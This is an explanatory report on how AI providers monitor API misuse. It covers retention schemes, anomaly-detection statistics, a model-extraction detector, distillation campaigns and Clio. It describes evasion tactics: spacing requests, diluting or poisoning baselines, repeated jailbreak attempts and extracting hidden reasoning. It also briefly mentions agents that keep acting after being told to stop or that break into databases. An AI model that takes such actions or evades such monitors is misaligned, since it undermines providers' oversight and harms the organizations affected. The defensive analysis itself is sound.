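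This summary comes from the vendor's announcement of the product meant to meet the objections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a cross-section of the market. Still, the objections are specific, and none depends on distrust of Anthropic. For example, a law firm could fully trust the access policy and still be unable to let an outsider read a client's file.

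### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI responded on August 19, 2026 with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted PSP with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), made the same comparison without naming Anthropic. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that judging each interaction separately, as its existing safety systems for ZDR customers did, was not enough. Its examples were people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that keep acting after being told to stop.

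PSP stores the customer's content either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the flagged content. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate using its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations if it appeals.

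A footnote in the announcement gives one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under ZDR the company keeps images that its scanner flags as such and has people review them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI already did this, and that PSP does not extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had ZDR.

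Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI differed less than the publicity suggested. In comments reported in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, he said they disagreed about how much original content the provider needs in addition to the alert. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert. He thought OpenAI's design was entirely feasible and that the hard part would be verifying it.

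OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and the paper seems to have appeared, since OpenAI's developer documentation now refers readers to its Appendix A. The documentation shows that the scheme has become more complicated than the preview suggested. A customer using ZDR with PSP must set up storage that it controls. But OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, if it notifies them in writing in advance. It can then apply one of two other arrangements:

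- Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. People may not review the content unless the law requires it.
- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

So OpenAI has kept the power to do to individual customers roughly what Anthropic did to all ZDR customers of one class of models. OpenAI's power is narrower, and the written notice it must give is a real protection. But a customer's ZDR agreement still doesn't guarantee ZDR for every future model.

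According to the documentation, under Private Retention OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. Sampling protects privacy, but it weakens a monitor that depends on linking requests. In a hypothetical example, a provider keeps a random 10% of requests and needs to see five related ones to recognise a campaign. The sample would contain about 20 requests from a campaign of 200, which is more than enough. For a campaign of 20, it would contain about two, with only a 4% chance of five or more. The documentation doesn't give the size of OpenAI's sample or an estimate of how much misuse PSP catches.

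### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets the customer hold the data. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, and that eligible customers would have ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready.

That interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with the argument for the June rule. In the same announcement, Anthropic maintains that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient. If that is right, Anthropic accepted insufficient monitoring of some of its largest customers for some months. It may simply have been losing business, or it may have judged that a well-known bank is unlikely to misuse the model, though it also mentions the theft of business customers' credentials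 as a reason for monitoring.

EFS entered public beta on November 23, and its operation can be pieced together from Anthropic's documentation and press reports:

1. The customer supplies storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access policies and the audit logs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the storage may be Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on how the customer reaches Claude.
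2. The customer sends Claude a request and gets an answer. The system writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the customer's storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on the setup instructions, notes that the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and response. The provider then deletes its temporary copy.
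3. Software scans the stored records for signs of serious misuse across requests. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that it does occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists some of the contents: the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect it from its storage or through an API and feed it into its existing security software.
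5. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets an alert of its own and some metadata from the monitoring, but it can't open the conversations.

Help Net Security reports that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the scans and other safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment.

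Exame reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly, which complicates the fifth step. A security team that receives a list of transcript IDs therefore needs either its own logs of the same conversations or an approved way to open the protected records. Customers should find out which they need before the first alert arrives.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Turow expected these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage. Staff may be the larger expense, since the customer now needs someone to handle the alerts.

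### What EFS does not cover

EFS covers requests sent through the Messages API, the usual way for a program to exchange messages with Claude. Several other features need to store data to work. According to the documentation, Anthropic refuses new batch processing jobs under EFS and does not run sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. Other features may still work, but EFS does not cover them. Files that a customer uploads stay with Anthropic until someone deletes them or they expire, and data from code execution can remain for up to 30 days.

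The second group is more dangerous for a customer that cares about privacy. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features, so a developer could turn on code execution and send client data outside the arrangement without seeing an error. Newer versions of the web search tool also send data outside it by default, because they use code execution to filter results. A customer that knows about the relevant setting can change it to prevent this.

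Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come when the beta opened. It is also unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged content under EFS. The documentation presents EFS as a form of ZDR, and the rule that allows Anthropic to keep flagged sessions for up to two years applies "even with ZDR". Yet Anthropic reportedly keeps no copy and can't open a flagged conversation. The rule may date from the older arrangement, but customers should ask for a written answer.

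### Whether "zero retention" is the right name

Critics can fairly object that a system isn't "zero retention" if it stores every conversation for 30 days and has software read them. As Exame points out, records still exist, but a different party keeps them and controls access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests asking any AI service where it stores data, how long it keeps it, and what it will do with it. A reader can't answer these questions for EFS from the phrase "zero data retention", except to say that the store is not Anthropic's.

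How much this matters depends on what the customer fears. If it fears a break-in at Anthropic or a curious employee there, EFS is much better than the June policy and nearly as good as the old ZDR. If it objects to any outside software reading its documents, EFS is worse than the old ZDR, because the software rereads them later. But that customer could hardly have used a hosted model anyway, since the model has to process a prompt to answer it. Metz reports that OpenAI is in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing.

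EFS also creates a risk for a company that had the old ZDR and kept no logs of its own. Such a company used to leave almost no record, but under EFS a month of its most sensitive conversations is stored in one place. Encryption makes them hard to steal, but a thief who obtained both the files and the means to decrypt them could read them all, and a court might order the company to preserve them.

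### Whether 30 days is the right number

Anthropic maintains that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security observes that this does not justify 30 days in particular. Anthropic also had not disclosed how long a period of traffic its software examines at once, which matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. If the software examines only three days at a time, the other 27 days of stored data are useful mainly for investigating afterwards.

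The 30-day figure may be a convention. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse logs for 30 days, and a month is a natural period for people used to monthly billing. A convention can still be reasonable, and Anthropic has a good reason to be vague about the exact window, since an attacker who knew it could pace a campaign around it.

Anthropic could still publish better evidence without revealing much. It could take operations that it has already confirmed and stopped, and replay its records of them through the monitor as if it had kept only one day of content, then seven, then 30, then 90. It could then count how many it would have caught each time, and how early. If seven days caught nearly as many as 30, the case for the longer period would be weak. But the result would overstate how well monitoring works in general, because it would include only operations that Anthropic had found. Public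 experiments like those of Brown and colleagues don't provide this evidence, because they were not designed to find the right retention period.

### When the customer reviews its own alerts

The most serious weakness of both PSP and EFS is that the person investigating an alert works for the organization that caused it. Often this does no harm. If a thief has stolen a company's key, the company is the victim and wants to know. If an agent has broken into a database without authorization, the company's security team can recognize this more easily than Anthropic can, because the team knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. Anthropic observes that human review is valuable for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and the customer's staff may do this more accurately than Anthropic's.

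It fails when the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company set up to develop malware would mark every Safety Case as a false alarm. A respectable company might do something similar if admitting the problem meant losing access to a model its business depended on. Many cases fall in between, because some of Anthropic's customers build products on Claude and serve thousands of their own users. Such a company has less reason to hide misuse by one of its users than its own, but it may still have some reason if that user pays for the product.

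Neither company relies entirely on the customer's honesty. Anthropic gets its own alert, and OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act. A provider could suspend an account with frequent, severe alerts even if the customer denies misuse. But without the conversations, it can't tell a malware developer from a security firm doing authorised tests, since both might trigger alerts of the same category and severity. It must either trust customers who deny misuse or suspend some innocent ones. Safety Retention also lets OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a suspicious customer and read what its classifiers flag from then on. It still couldn't read earlier conversations unless the customer agreed to share them.

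Eligibility rules reduce the risk. Both schemes are limited to approved organizations, so a criminal can't gain access by opening an account with a stolen credit card. Banks and law firms also have reputations to protect. For these customers, stolen credentials and errant agents are probably greater dangers than deliberate misuse by the company, and EFS is reasonably well designed for both. The same design would be a poor choice for customers the provider had not vetted.

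The provider is also limited in what it can learn. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies use the stored conversations to train classifiers, and their staff never review them. The provider will therefore find out about the monitor's mistakes, and about kinds of misuse that nobody had listed, only if customers report them. If customers allowed it, the provider could learn some of this from summaries that combine many conversations without revealing any of them.

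### Data-protection law

Several of these questions are legal as well as practical. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and chats contain a lot of it. An organization must collect such data for specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so a provider that keeps content for 30 days should be able to explain why seven wouldn't be enough. Critics of Anthropic's rule have asked for the same explanation.

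The provider also needs a legal basis for reading the content. For security monitoring, this is often the provider's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of the people affected. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse as a purpose, including by monitoring any content that users submit or exchange. A provider has to name its purpose, but doing so doesn't show that every form of monitoring is proportionate. The law protects information about health, religion or sexuality more strictly, but a provider can't easily filter it out before storing a conversation, because people mention it in passing.

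Hashing user IDs reduces privacy risk but doesn't by itself exempt the data from data protection law. The data generally remains personal data for a business that can still connect the hashes to people, as the business that created them usually can.

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for customers who use its API directly. A business customer that is responsible for its clients' data has to account for each company that handles it, which helps to explain why the June policy caused so much trouble. Moving the storage to a cloud company that the customer already uses avoids only part of this work, because the AI provider's software still reads the data for safety purposes that are partly the provider's own.

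Privacy law does not always favor deletion. Anthropic's arrangement for HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs and does not require immediate deletion. Anthropic tells organizations with medical data that they don't also need zero data retention. OpenAI allows customers with the right agreement to process medical records under its two retention schemes. Some customers who said they could not accept retention may have been bound more by their contracts and internal rules than by law.

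Adopting PSP or EFS does not by itself make a company compliant. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such designs might comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on how they are implemented and on guidance from regulators. If a European company adopts EFS, for instance, its own security staff will read flagged conversations that employees believed were private, and the company will have to justify this to those employees under the GDPR.

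## Comparing one account's traffic with normal use

A provider that keeps the right records can build a baseline for each account or for each API key, the secret string that a customer's program sends with its requests. Baselines for each key are usually more sensitive. Suppose a company has one key for translating manuals and another for its programmers. If requests made with the translation key start producing Python code at 3 a.m., the change is obvious in that key's record but might go unnoticed in the company's combined traffic.

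### Building the baseline

The baseline should cover several features of use, because different kinds of misuse affect different features. Any of these features can also change for harmless reasons.

| Feature | What to measure | A harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests and words per hour or day | A product launch |
| Hours | The share of requests in each hour of the week | A new office in another time zone |
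| Location | The networks and countries that requests come from | A move to a different cloud company |
| Topics | The share of requests on each topic, or the average embedding | A new project |
| Tools | How often the model calls each tool | An update to the customer's agent |
| Repetition | The share of pairs of prompts that are nearly identical | A new template |

Volume, hours and location need only metadata, but software has to process the prompts to measure topics and repetition.

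The provider must also choose how long a window of activity to compare with the baseline. Short windows allow a quick response but are noisy. If an account averages five requests an hour and they arrive at random, the standard deviation is the square root of five, about 2.2, which is 45% of the average. At an average of 2,000 requests a day, it is about 45, or only 2%, though real accounts vary more than this because people's workloads change. A quiet Sunday looks unusual next to an average day, so the provider should compare it with earlier Sundays, but a 30-day baseline contains only four or five of them.

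When a provider compares an account with others, a few very large customers can distort the baseline. Suppose 99 accounts send 200 requests a day and one sends 100,000. The average is about 1,200 and the standard deviation about 9,900. A new account that sends 20,000 requests a day, a hundred times the typical number, is then only 1.9 standard deviations above average. If the provider takes logarithms of the request counts first, the same account is more than seven standard deviations above average. It also helps to compare similar accounts, such as those that use the same product for a similar purpose.

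### Combining several features

The simplest score for a single feature is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the baseline average and σ is the baseline standard deviation. An account that averages 2,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 150 gets a z-score of 4 on a day with 2,600 requests.

If a provider scores each feature separately, false alarms become more frequent as it adds features. A normally distributed feature lies more than three standard deviations from its average on about 0.27% of days. With 20 such features, all independent, at least one does so on about 5% of days. Separate scores also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

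Suppose an account's daily request and word counts have a correlation of 0.9, because more requests usually mean more text. One day the request count is two standard deviations above average and the word count is two below. Neither would trigger an alert set at three standard deviations, but the combination is very unusual and may mean that someone is sending many very short requests.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. If **x** is the list of new values, **μ** the list of averages and Σ the covariance matrix (a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), the distance is:

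D = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With z₁ = 2, z₂ = −2 and ρ = 0.9, D² is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. If both values are two standard deviations high, as on an ordinary busy day, D² is 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 and D is about 2.1. D is much larger in the first case because the features normally move together. The difference between the two z-scores has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2ρ), about 0.45, so a difference of 4 is almost nine standard deviations.

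If the daily values followed a normal distribution, about 12% of days would have a distance of 2.1 or more, and a distance of 8.9 would almost never occur. Extreme days are more common in real usage, so a provider should set its threshold from the distances it observed on past days.

The method needs a lot of history because, with 20 features, the provider has to estimate 20 variances and 190 correlations. Thirty days of data from one account is far too little. Errors in the correlations can make a harmless combination of feature values look almost impossible. One remedy is to estimate the correlations from many similar accounts and only the averages from the account itself.

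The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal values form a single cloud around the average. If some accounts are chatbots and others process documents overnight, there may be two clouds with nothing normal in between. An isolation forest, a method from 2008, avoids this assumption. It splits the data repeatedly at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each account from the rest. Unusual accounts need fewer splits. But the method works less well when many unusual accounts resemble one another, as they do when one operator runs thousands of them.

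### Comparing whole windows of requests

All these scores reduce a day's requests to totals and averages, which can hide a change. For example, the average embedding might hardly change if a customer that used to ask half its questions about chemistry and half about law started asking only about chemical patents.

A two-sample test uses more of the information. It compares a window of the account's recent requests with a sample of normal traffic and estimates whether both came from the same distribution. It can detect a difference even when no single request looks odd. For example, a hundred questions about medieval history may each be ordinary, but an equally large random sample of normal traffic would almost never contain so many.

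Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such test. Software turns each request into an embedding and gives every pair of requests a similarity score, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Then:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the normal sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the window and the normal sample come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.55 within the window, 0.40 within the normal sample and 0.35 between them, MMD² is 0.55 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.25. To interpret that value, the provider needs to know how large MMD² gets by chance, which it can find out by comparing many samples of normal traffic with each other.

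### A detector for model extraction

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied this test to people who query a model to copy it. Their detector compares a batch of 1,500 requests, from one account or several, with 20 random samples of harmless traffic. It flags the batch if the average MMD² exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared harmless samples with each other 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the results. The detector therefore needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider rarely knows how the next attacker will write prompts.

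With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows, well below the 5% that the threshold might suggest. The rate was probably this low because the detector averages 20 comparisons, which removes much of the random variation. When Liu and colleagues used only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic. The attack prompts came from four published methods for copying models and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal prompts included medical conversations from WildChat, news articles and film reviews. The researchers also adapted six earlier methods to the same embeddings and windows. The table shows the percentage of windows that each method flagged.

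| Method | What it measures | No attack prompts | 5% attack prompts | 10% attack prompts | All attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between two sets of prompts | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance from the centre of normal prompts | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | Share of pairs that are very similar | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| DATE | Oddness of the wording, as judged by a trained model | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 99.3 |
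| Pseudo-class energy | Distance from clusters of normal prompts | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| CAP | How widely the prompts are spread | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | Distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |

The Mahalanobis method caught more of the windows with 5% attack prompts, but it also flagged about 14% of harmless windows. In a test on five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised its detection of these windows from 74.4% to 83.6%, while its false positive rate rose only to 1.6%. So MMD's advantage does not seem to come only from a stricter threshold.

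Looking for deviations in both directions was important for several of the older methods, because extraction prompts may be unusually similar to each other or unusually varied. SEAT's average detection rate fell from 78.2% to 33.9% when Liu and colleagues flagged only deviations in the direction its designers had expected.

Good results on one kind of data may not carry over to another, as happened with PRADA. It was designed for image models, and the reported detection rate in its original tests was 100%, with no false positives. When Liu and colleagues applied it to text without adapting it, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. MMD might also perform worse on traffic unlike its test data.

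### What happens when attackers mix with other users

The windows with 5% or 10% attack prompts represent traffic pooled from several users, or an attacker who adds harmless prompts as cover. Detection quickly gets harder as the share of attack prompts falls. MMD is the distance between the averages of two sets of prompts in a mathematical space. If the average attack prompt is a distance δ from the average normal prompt, then the average of a window in which a share ρ of prompts are attacks is only ρδ from the normal average. The expected value of MMD² is therefore ρ²δ², which is 1/100 of its value for a pure attack when the share is 10%, and 1/400 when it is 5%.

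Larger windows improve detection because the random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts. On the five pairs, detection at a 10% share rose from 4.8% with 100 prompts to 93.6% with 1,500. But if the attacker's share halves, the window must be about four times as large to detect it as reliably. By this reasoning, reaching the same 93.6% detection rate at a 1% share would take about 150,000 prompts. A provider should therefore test accounts separately where it can, instead of pooling all its traffic.

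The 0.3% false positive rate is probably too optimistic for a general-purpose model. In most of the fourteen pairs, "normal" meant prompts for one task, such as classifying film reviews, and the harmless test windows came from the same dataset as the baseline. A real provider's customers use its model for thousands of different tasks. If a law firm opens an account and sends 1,500 contracts, its traffic will differ from the average as clearly as an attacker's would, and a two-sample test against all traffic will flag it. Comparing the firm's traffic with its own earlier traffic avoids this, but only once the account has a history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test production traffic, multi-turn conversations or tool use.

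They also tested attackers who chose prompts that resembled normal use, with film reviews as the normal task. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one version of the attack and 78% for another, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. Choosing prompts this way also lowered the copied model's accuracy from about 76% to 67%. Some of the distillation cases suggest that attackers who can obtain genuine users' prompts may avoid this loss.

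### Stolen credentials

Comparing an account's traffic with its own past is most useful when someone else starts using the account. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole API keys for AI services during several intrusions. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

A careful thief may barely change the number of requests made with a stolen key. If the account averages 2,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 150, a thief can add 300 a day and raise the z-score only to 2. Other features are harder to imitate. If the customer had used the key to write product descriptions and the thief used it to break into networks, the requests would involve entirely new topics and tools. They would probably also come from a new location, unless the thief had rented a server near the victim's.

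Three weeks of theft is also long enough to distort the baseline. Suppose the thief adds 1,000 requests a day, and the provider compares each day with the previous 30. The z-score is 6.7 on the first day and 4.1 on the second, because the baseline then includes a day of theft, which raises the average and the standard deviation. It falls to 3.2 on the third day and 2.7 on the fourth, so an alert set at three standard deviations stops after three days. The provider can prevent this by leaving flagged days out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them.

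That doesn't help if the change is too slow for any day to be flagged. Suppose an account makes 15 more requests each day than the day before. After 100 days, its daily total is 75% higher, but a typical day is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the previous 30. A second comparison, with the account's traffic three months earlier, would reveal the increase. Many honest customers' traffic grows this fast, though, so the provider would also have to check whether the topics or tools had changed.

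Liu and colleagues measured how detection changes when attack prompts get into the sample of normal traffic used as a baseline. When attack prompts made up 1% of the sample, detection of windows with 5% attack prompts fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the sample, detection fell to 0.3%, because those windows now matched the baseline. Harmless windows no longer matched it, and the detector flagged 62.7% of them. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted sample and controlling what enters it later, but with real traffic a provider can only be reasonably confident that a sample is clean.

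### Many attempts at a refused request

Repeated attempts at a refused request, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, leave a high rate of refusals and many nearly identical prompts in the account's record. If the model normally refuses 0.5% of an account's requests, the provider would expect one refusal in 200 requests, and 20 would almost never occur by chance.

A provider can measure repetition in a similar way to SEAT. It chooses a similarity cutoff that only 1% of pairs of normal prompts exceed. A window of 200 prompts contains 19,900 pairs, so about 199 would normally exceed the cutoff. If 50 of the prompts are variations of one request, they form 1,225 similar pairs, which raises the share of pairs above the cutoff from 1% to about 7%. The measure is sensitive because the number of similar pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variations.

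These attempts may arrive within minutes, so the window should be short. It should also include the model's replies. Forty refusals followed by an answer are more worrying than forty refusals alone, because the last attempt may have worked.

Each trace has innocent causes. A faulty program may resend a refused prompt hundreds of times, but the copies will usually be identical, while a person trying to get around a refusal changes the wording. A developer whose legitimate request keeps being refused will also change the wording, so the provider needs to look at what the request was for and whether the user moved on to a different problem or kept trying to get around the same refusal.

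Distillers also test ways to get past refusals. Anthropic reports that one company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the step-by-step reasoning that Claude writes before an answer. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The similarity measure might miss a test like this because the techniques varied. Counting refusals would work better, as would a classifier that recognised what all the requests were trying to obtain.

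### Distillation at large scale

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed new distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, it produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days.

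The figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic told two US senators in June about 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The periods overlap, but the later count has five times as many exchanges and far fewer accounts. The September report also mentions a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts and a second pool that took over when Anthropic banned the first, so the figure of 3,500 accounts may refer only to the peak.

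Besides the volume and repetition that exposed earlier campaigns, Anthropic looks for content that would be valuable for training a model. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this instruction let Anthropic link the accounts to a single operation. Most businesses that build on a model use a fixed instruction, but unrelated businesses rarely use the same one. Once the provider knows the wording, it can search for it as a signature.

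How quickly an account switches to a new model can also be informative. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly, so this is weak evidence by itself.

The size of a campaign doesn't determine how easy it is to detect in any one account. Dividing Anthropic's counts of exchanges by its counts of accounts gives rough daily averages per account, which show how long each account would take to fill a window of 1,500 requests.

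| Campaign | Exchanges per account per day | Days to fill the window |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | about 860 | 2 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | about 280 | 5 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | about 13 | 113 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | about 6 | 269 |

A detector like the one Liu and colleagues built could test an Alibaba account within two days, but it would need about nine months for a typical Moonshot account, which sent no more traffic than an ordinary person might. To detect Moonshot's campaign sooner, the provider would have to know which accounts belonged together and combine their traffic.

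Moonshot's prompts would also have looked normal, because many came from real people. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude without showing them the results. A two-sample test would find little difference between these requests and normal use. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't have to send Claude any requests to get those.

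Extracting the reasoning left a clearer trace. Claude's API normally returns a coded reference to its full reasoning, which later requests can use. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. A provider could look for references used in a session other than the one that created them. This rule doesn't need a baseline of normal use, so it would work on an account's first day.

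### How strong the attributions are

Statistical methods can show that accounts are behaving strangely, but they can't identify the company behind them. Anthropic says it relies on metadata for this. In February it mentioned internet addresses, details of the accounts' infrastructure, and information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic claimed high confidence in its September attributions, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

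Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not responded to questions about the June allegations. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology and that distillation was a common technique.

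China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a similar accusation from US security agencies, which had named six Chinese companies on September 8. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral practice that US companies also use. The ministry spoke a day before Anthropic published its report, so it was not answering Anthropic's detailed allegations about fixed instructions and forwarded requests. The agencies' warning gives Anthropic's account some support, although Exame's list of the six companies does not include Xiaomi or SenseTime.

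Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts and forwarding customers' data. An unusual pattern of requests also doesn't prove that a particular company was responsible. For someone building a detector, who ran the accounts matters less than whether they were coordinated, and the shared instruction is fairly good evidence that the accounts attributed to Alibaba were.

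### New accounts

For a new account, the provider can start with the average for similar accounts and give the account's own history more weight as it grows:

baseline = (n × own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days of history, and k is the number of days before the account's history counts as much as the group's. Suppose similar accounts average 100 requests a day, a new account has averaged 1,000 over its first seven days, and k is 14. The baseline is then (7 × 1,000 + 14 × 100) / 21 = 400 requests a day. With a small k, the baseline adapts quickly to honest customers, but a distiller can also make heavy use look normal within days.

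Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers' habits change, so the group average has to be recent. Attackers can also prepare by opening accounts and using them harmlessly for a month, or by stealing accounts with a long history.

Providers can put tighter limits on new accounts until the accounts have some history. This would slow a campaign like Alibaba's, which made hundreds of requests per account per day. Moonshot's campaign made six per account per day, and few honest customers would accept a limit low enough to affect it.

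### Accounts that serve many people

A reseller's account combines the traffic of many customers, so one customer's misuse can go unnoticed in the total. Anthropic describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research. If that hour had produced 150 of 30,000 messages, or 0.5%, the account's expected MMD² would have been 1/40,000 of the value for that customer alone.

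A reseller's account may look more normal than an honest customer's, because the more unrelated people share an account, the more its traffic resembles the provider's traffic as a whole. A test against all traffic will therefore give it a low anomaly score. Comparing it with single-user accounts works better, because few people ask about Korean tax law, compiler errors and wedding speeches in the same minute, day and night. Honest businesses that serve many users look similar to resellers, but if they send user IDs, the provider can build a baseline for each user instead of for the account.

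## Grouping conversations to find misuse nobody had listed

Account baselines can miss campaigns like Moonshot's, in which each account sends only a few ordinary requests. A provider can instead group similar conversations across accounts, have a model describe each group, and read the descriptions. The provider doesn't need a list of the kinds of misuse to look for.

The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. Clio sorts a whole sample of past conversations at once, so it can't act as quickly as a monitor that groups requests as they arrive, like the one Brown and colleagues built.

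### How Clio works

A run has six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is a "facet". It is at most two sentences long and should leave out names, places and other proper nouns. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns one facet, usually the user's request, into an embedding of 768 numbers.
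3. An algorithm known as k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. A larger version of Claude names and describes each cluster. It sees 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside, so that it can work out what sets the cluster apart.
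5. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings. A typical run might have 1,000 clusters under 100 headings, which in turn fall under 10.
6. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that reveal private information.

Analysts can browse the results as a map or a tree and color the clusters by another facet, such as the share of requests Claude refused.

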